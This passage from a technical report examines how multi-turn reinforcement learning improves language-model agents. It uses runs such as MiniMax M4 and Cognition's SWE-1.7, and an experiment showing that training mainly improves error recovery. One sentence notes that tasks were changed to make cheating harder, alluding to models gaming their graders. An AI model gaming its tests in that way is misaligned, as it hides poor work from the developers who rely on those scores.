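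MiniMax planned to publish M4's weights a few weeks after launch, according to another Chinese technology report, 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). Outsiders could then test the finished model and train it further, but they would also need the version from before RL to measure the effect of the 20%.

MiniMax's M4 also followed a setback with the previous model, M3. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Yan Junjie, discussed the setback at an event on December 6 and said that the company had rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year. The setback may have had little to do with RL. But companies find it much easier to talk about a failure once the next model has succeeded, so public accounts of large runs probably overstate how reliably they work.

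### SWE-1.7 and other before-and-after comparisons

Cognition's SWE-1.7, from July 2026, is an example of additional RL on a model that had already been through extensive RL. Pan and colleagues started from the open model Kimi K2.7 and compared SWE-1.7 with the coding version of Kimi K2.7.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 12.2 points | 17% |
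| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 8.8 points | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | 4.3 points | 16% |

SWE-1.7 gained the most points on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, which reflects the company's idea of good software engineering. A developer's model is likely to do best on a test that rewards what it was trained for. But scores on the other two benchmarks also rose, and failures fell by the largest proportion on Terminal-Bench, where SWE-1.7 solved about eight more of the 89 tasks.

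Pan and colleagues argue that these gains challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling", a point beyond which RL can't improve a model much. Their result is evidence against a ceiling at the level Kimi's developers had reached. But we can't predict from it how much the next round would add, because Cognition also changed the tasks, the infrastructure and the methods for keeping training stable, and more RL of the same kind might have added less.

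The run also shows that a developer can spread this kind of training over distant data centers. Cognition used clusters on three continents and sent updated weights between them through ordinary online storage. The machines that generate episodes need the latest weights and send back text and probabilities, which take up far less space than the weights. They don't need to exchange data with one another at every step.

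For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored in 4 bits each takes up about 500 gigabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 400 seconds, slightly less than the 445 seconds of the 50-turn episode in the earlier illustration. Because of this delay, some episodes come from older weights, so this arrangement depends on the corrections for off-policy data. In return, the trainer can use chips wherever they are free.

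Cognition also filtered out tasks the model learned little from and changed others to make cheating harder. It used an alternating length penalty to encourage the model to be concise without giving up correct answers. The final model combined these measures with the learned summaries described earlier, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

The T1 experiments described earlier better separate the effects of imitation and RL. RL improved a 122-billion-parameter model more than imitation did, although weak demonstrations probably widened the gap. Together, the T1 and SWE-1.7 results are strong evidence that RL on long tasks can improve large models substantially.

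Microsoft AI (2026) says that RL training of its model MAI-Thinking-1, which had seen no examples of written reasoning beforehand, stayed productive over thousands of steps. Several of the collapses in small models came within the first few hundred. The company credits its RL recipe, its infrastructure and a stage in which the model learned from its own outputs. Like MiniMax, it trained specialists, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety.

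Both companies train specialist models, which suggests that training on every kind of task in a single run is still awkward, even for companies that can afford it. A coding task may take hours and end in a clear pass or fail, while a safety question takes one turn and the answer has to be graded by judgment. Separate runs let each kind of task have its own schedule and grader.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed

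The Huxiu review reports that all eleven models ahead of M4 on the Artificial Analysis index are closed. Companies with commercial reasons to keep it private therefore probably hold the strongest evidence about scaling.

The documents from OpenAI and Google discussed earlier, on WebGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, don't explain how the companies train their current agents.

The same review summarizes a recent post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. According to the summary, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. That limit is roughly 300 times the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Kaplan argues that outsiders have overestimated how much compute a frontier model needs. He attributes the lower requirement to AI making research more productive, and says that large-scale RL now improves models more than pretraining does.

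Kaplan's account fits MiniMax's decision to spend more on RL. But the compute figure covers training as a whole, and RL can include single answers to math problems as well as long tasks with tools, so the figure doesn't show how much multi-turn RL contributed to Claude.

### Better recovery without better steps

Benchmark scores also don't show what a model has learned. It might choose better actions throughout an episode, or it might make as many mistakes as before but fix more of them. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on models small enough to train many times.

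Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO, sampling 16 attempts per task, in four environments:

- FrozenLake is the grid with holes, here without the random slipping, and allows up to 70 turns.
- DeepCoder-MT is a set of programming problems in which the model submits a program, sees which tests it fails and tries again, up to ten times.
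- BFCL-v3 tests tool calls over a conversation of up to 24 turns.
- InterCode-SQL asks the model to query a database in up to ten turns.

To compare single steps fairly, the researchers collected situations from episodes by both the trained and the untrained model. In each situation, they had both models propose 16 next actions and averaged their quality. They measured quality in FrozenLake by the exact value of each move, which they could calculate, and in DeepCoder-MT by the share of tests the proposed program passed.

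The trained model proposed better actions than the untrained model in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones, and its average action was slightly worse. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

The researchers then put the models into situations where something had just gone wrong. In FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move that led away from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model damaged the program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model did much better in these situations.

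| Measure after an error | Environment | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model's next action was better | FrozenLake | – | 65.7% |
| Situations in which the trained model's next action was better | DeepCoder-MT | – | 67.3% |
| Success from that point | FrozenLake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Success from that point | DeepCoder-MT | 22.9% | 38.5% |

In the kettle conversation, an agent with these habits might pull up the toaster order as often as before training, but notice the mistake more often and search again. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the researchers inserted the errors, and a model may detect damage to a program more easily than a mistake it has just made.

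The decline in step quality may also look worse than it is. The FrozenLake values were discounted, so a detour made a move less valuable, but the training reward was the same however long the model took within the limit. In DeepCoder-MT, submitting a rough program can be a sensible way to find out what the tests check, but the measure counts it as a poor step. The trained model may have learned to use spare turns because training didn't penalize them.

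#### When turns run short

Recovery uses up turns, so it should help less when the model has fewer of them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by lowering the turn limit and telling the model how many turns it had left. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. BudgetMix is a variant of the training explained below.

| Environment | Turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
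|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | A quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake | All | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | A quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| DeepCoder-MT | All | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL-v3 | A quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| BFCL-v3 | All | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | A quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| InterCode-SQL | All | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary GRPO added between 3.8 and 12.5 points when the model had all its turns, but with a quarter of them it gave no improvement and usually made the model slightly worse. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and its DeepCoder-MT score with a quarter of the turns fell from 42.8 to 31.5. Some FrozenLake and BFCL-v3 tasks are impossible in so few turns, but a model can in principle solve any of the programming and database tasks in one turn.

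A simple calculation shows how these findings fit together. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and an untrained model and a trained model each get a step right on the first try 70% of the time. The untrained model never repairs an error, so it succeeds in 0.08% of its attempts. The trained model repairs two-thirds of its errors, using one extra turn for each repair. This raises its success rate to 90% per step and, if it has enough turns, to 12% for the whole task. If the limit is exactly 20 turns, neither model has a spare turn for repairs, and both succeed 0.08% of the time.

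The same calculation helps interpret another result from Zhu and colleagues, in which the trained model still solved more tasks than the untrained one when both were allowed up to 128 attempts at each task. Earlier research on single answers had suggested that RL mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do with enough attempts. In the example, the untrained model has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so an increase in how often it makes repairs would look like a new ability, even though it could already perform each individual action.

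The researchers found some evidence for this on Terminal-Bench. The untrained model assigned the trained model's actions only a somewhat lower probability than its own. But over a whole successful episode, the trained model assigned its text a probability about $10^{99}$ times higher than the untrained model did. The factor is so large partly because it includes the wording of all the reasoning, and small differences multiply over thousands of tokens, as they do in the importance ratios discussed earlier.

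#### Dense signals and BudgetMix

Scoring individual steps could help a model make fewer errors. In FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate the true value of each move, using that value as a process reward kept performance much steadier when few turns were available. GiGPO and PPO also helped. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model reached about 38% with either method, compared with 28.7% with GRPO.

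This didn't carry over well to the other tasks. On BFCL-v3 with a quarter of the turns, GiGPO reached 3.4% and PPO 4.2%, little better than the untrained model's 3.0%. Using a strong language model to grade each step didn't give consistently good rewards either. These results support the earlier explanation of why large runs often keep a single score per episode, since good step rewards are easiest to get in environments simple enough to solve exactly.

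BudgetMix varies the turn limit during training and leaves the reward unchanged. For each task, it picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns, in steps of 10%. All the attempts that GRPO compares get the same limit, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. The model therefore has to learn when it has enough turns left to explore and when it must get the next action right.

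Averaged across both model sizes and all three algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, and about 1 with all of them. The quality of single steps also stayed level or rose slightly during training. So the weakness under tight turn limits seems to come largely from always training with a generous limit, and isn't inherent to multi-turn RL.

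It is uncertain whether the same holds for models hundreds of times larger. In one demonstration, M4 worked for 24 hours and made more than 4,000 tool calls to build a web browser, a task that requires recovering from errors. It also produced about 143 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, twice the median for comparable models. Both facts are consistent with gains that depend on working longer, but large models may also have learned to choose better steps.

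The distinction matters most for actions that an agent can't undo. A programming agent can run the tests again after a bad edit, but a refund agent that sends money to the wrong card may notice at once and still be unable to get it back. So a higher success rate on tasks where mistakes can be fixed is a poor guide to how careful an agent will be on tasks where they can't.

### The four explanations again

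These runs count most clearly against the idea that multi-turn RL needed a new kind of algorithm. MiniMax trained M4's specialists with CISPO, which modestly changes how PPO handles importance ratios. Zhu and colleagues got sizeable gains from ordinary GRPO and from PPO with its usual clipping limits. Of these methods, only PPO, through its critic, estimates in advance which turns deserve credit.

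Cognition had to prevent entropy collapse and correct for differences between its training and generation software, and MiniMax had to keep small updates from vanishing in 4-bit numbers. Many of these fixes are numerical and would also help when training on single answers. Calling them algorithms or engineering is mostly a matter of labels, but a laboratory that tried a long run without them could easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

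Large training runs strongly support the explanation that a shortage of environments and graders held back scaling. MiniMax needed tasks for 28 specialists and an automated process to check them, and Cognition lists its task pipeline among the main reasons for SWE-1.7's success. As the explanation predicted, the developers applied fairly familiar update rules to a large new supply of tasks. But they also increased compute and the quality of the starting model at about the same time, which makes the effect of the added tasks hard to isolate. Language models now build much of the task supply, so better environments are partly a result of better models.

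Stronger starting models almost certainly helped, although size alone can't be the reason. Qwen3-4B has less than a fortieth as many parameters as WebGPT's largest model, yet RL improved it in all four of Zhu and colleagues' environments. It also benefited from several more years of progress in pretraining. The large runs can't isolate the effect of a stronger starting model, because they all combine a modern model with modern tasks. A more useful experiment would be to run a 2026 recipe, with its environments and graders, on a model about as capable as the original GPT-3. If the recipe failed on that model but worked on Qwen3-4B, weak models would be the better explanation for the slow start of multi-turn RL.

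The remaining explanation is that laboratories had easier ways to improve their models. This fits the increase in RL compute, which was less than 2% of pretraining compute for InstructGPT and 20% for M4. Cognition started from another company's finished model, so further training was the obvious way to improve it. However, companies would also have used more compute for RL if it had only recently begun to work. The published runs show what developers chose to do once they had capable models, large collections of tasks and software for long episodes. To find out why they didn't start earlier, we would need records of what they tried between 2021 and 2024, what it cost and why they stopped.
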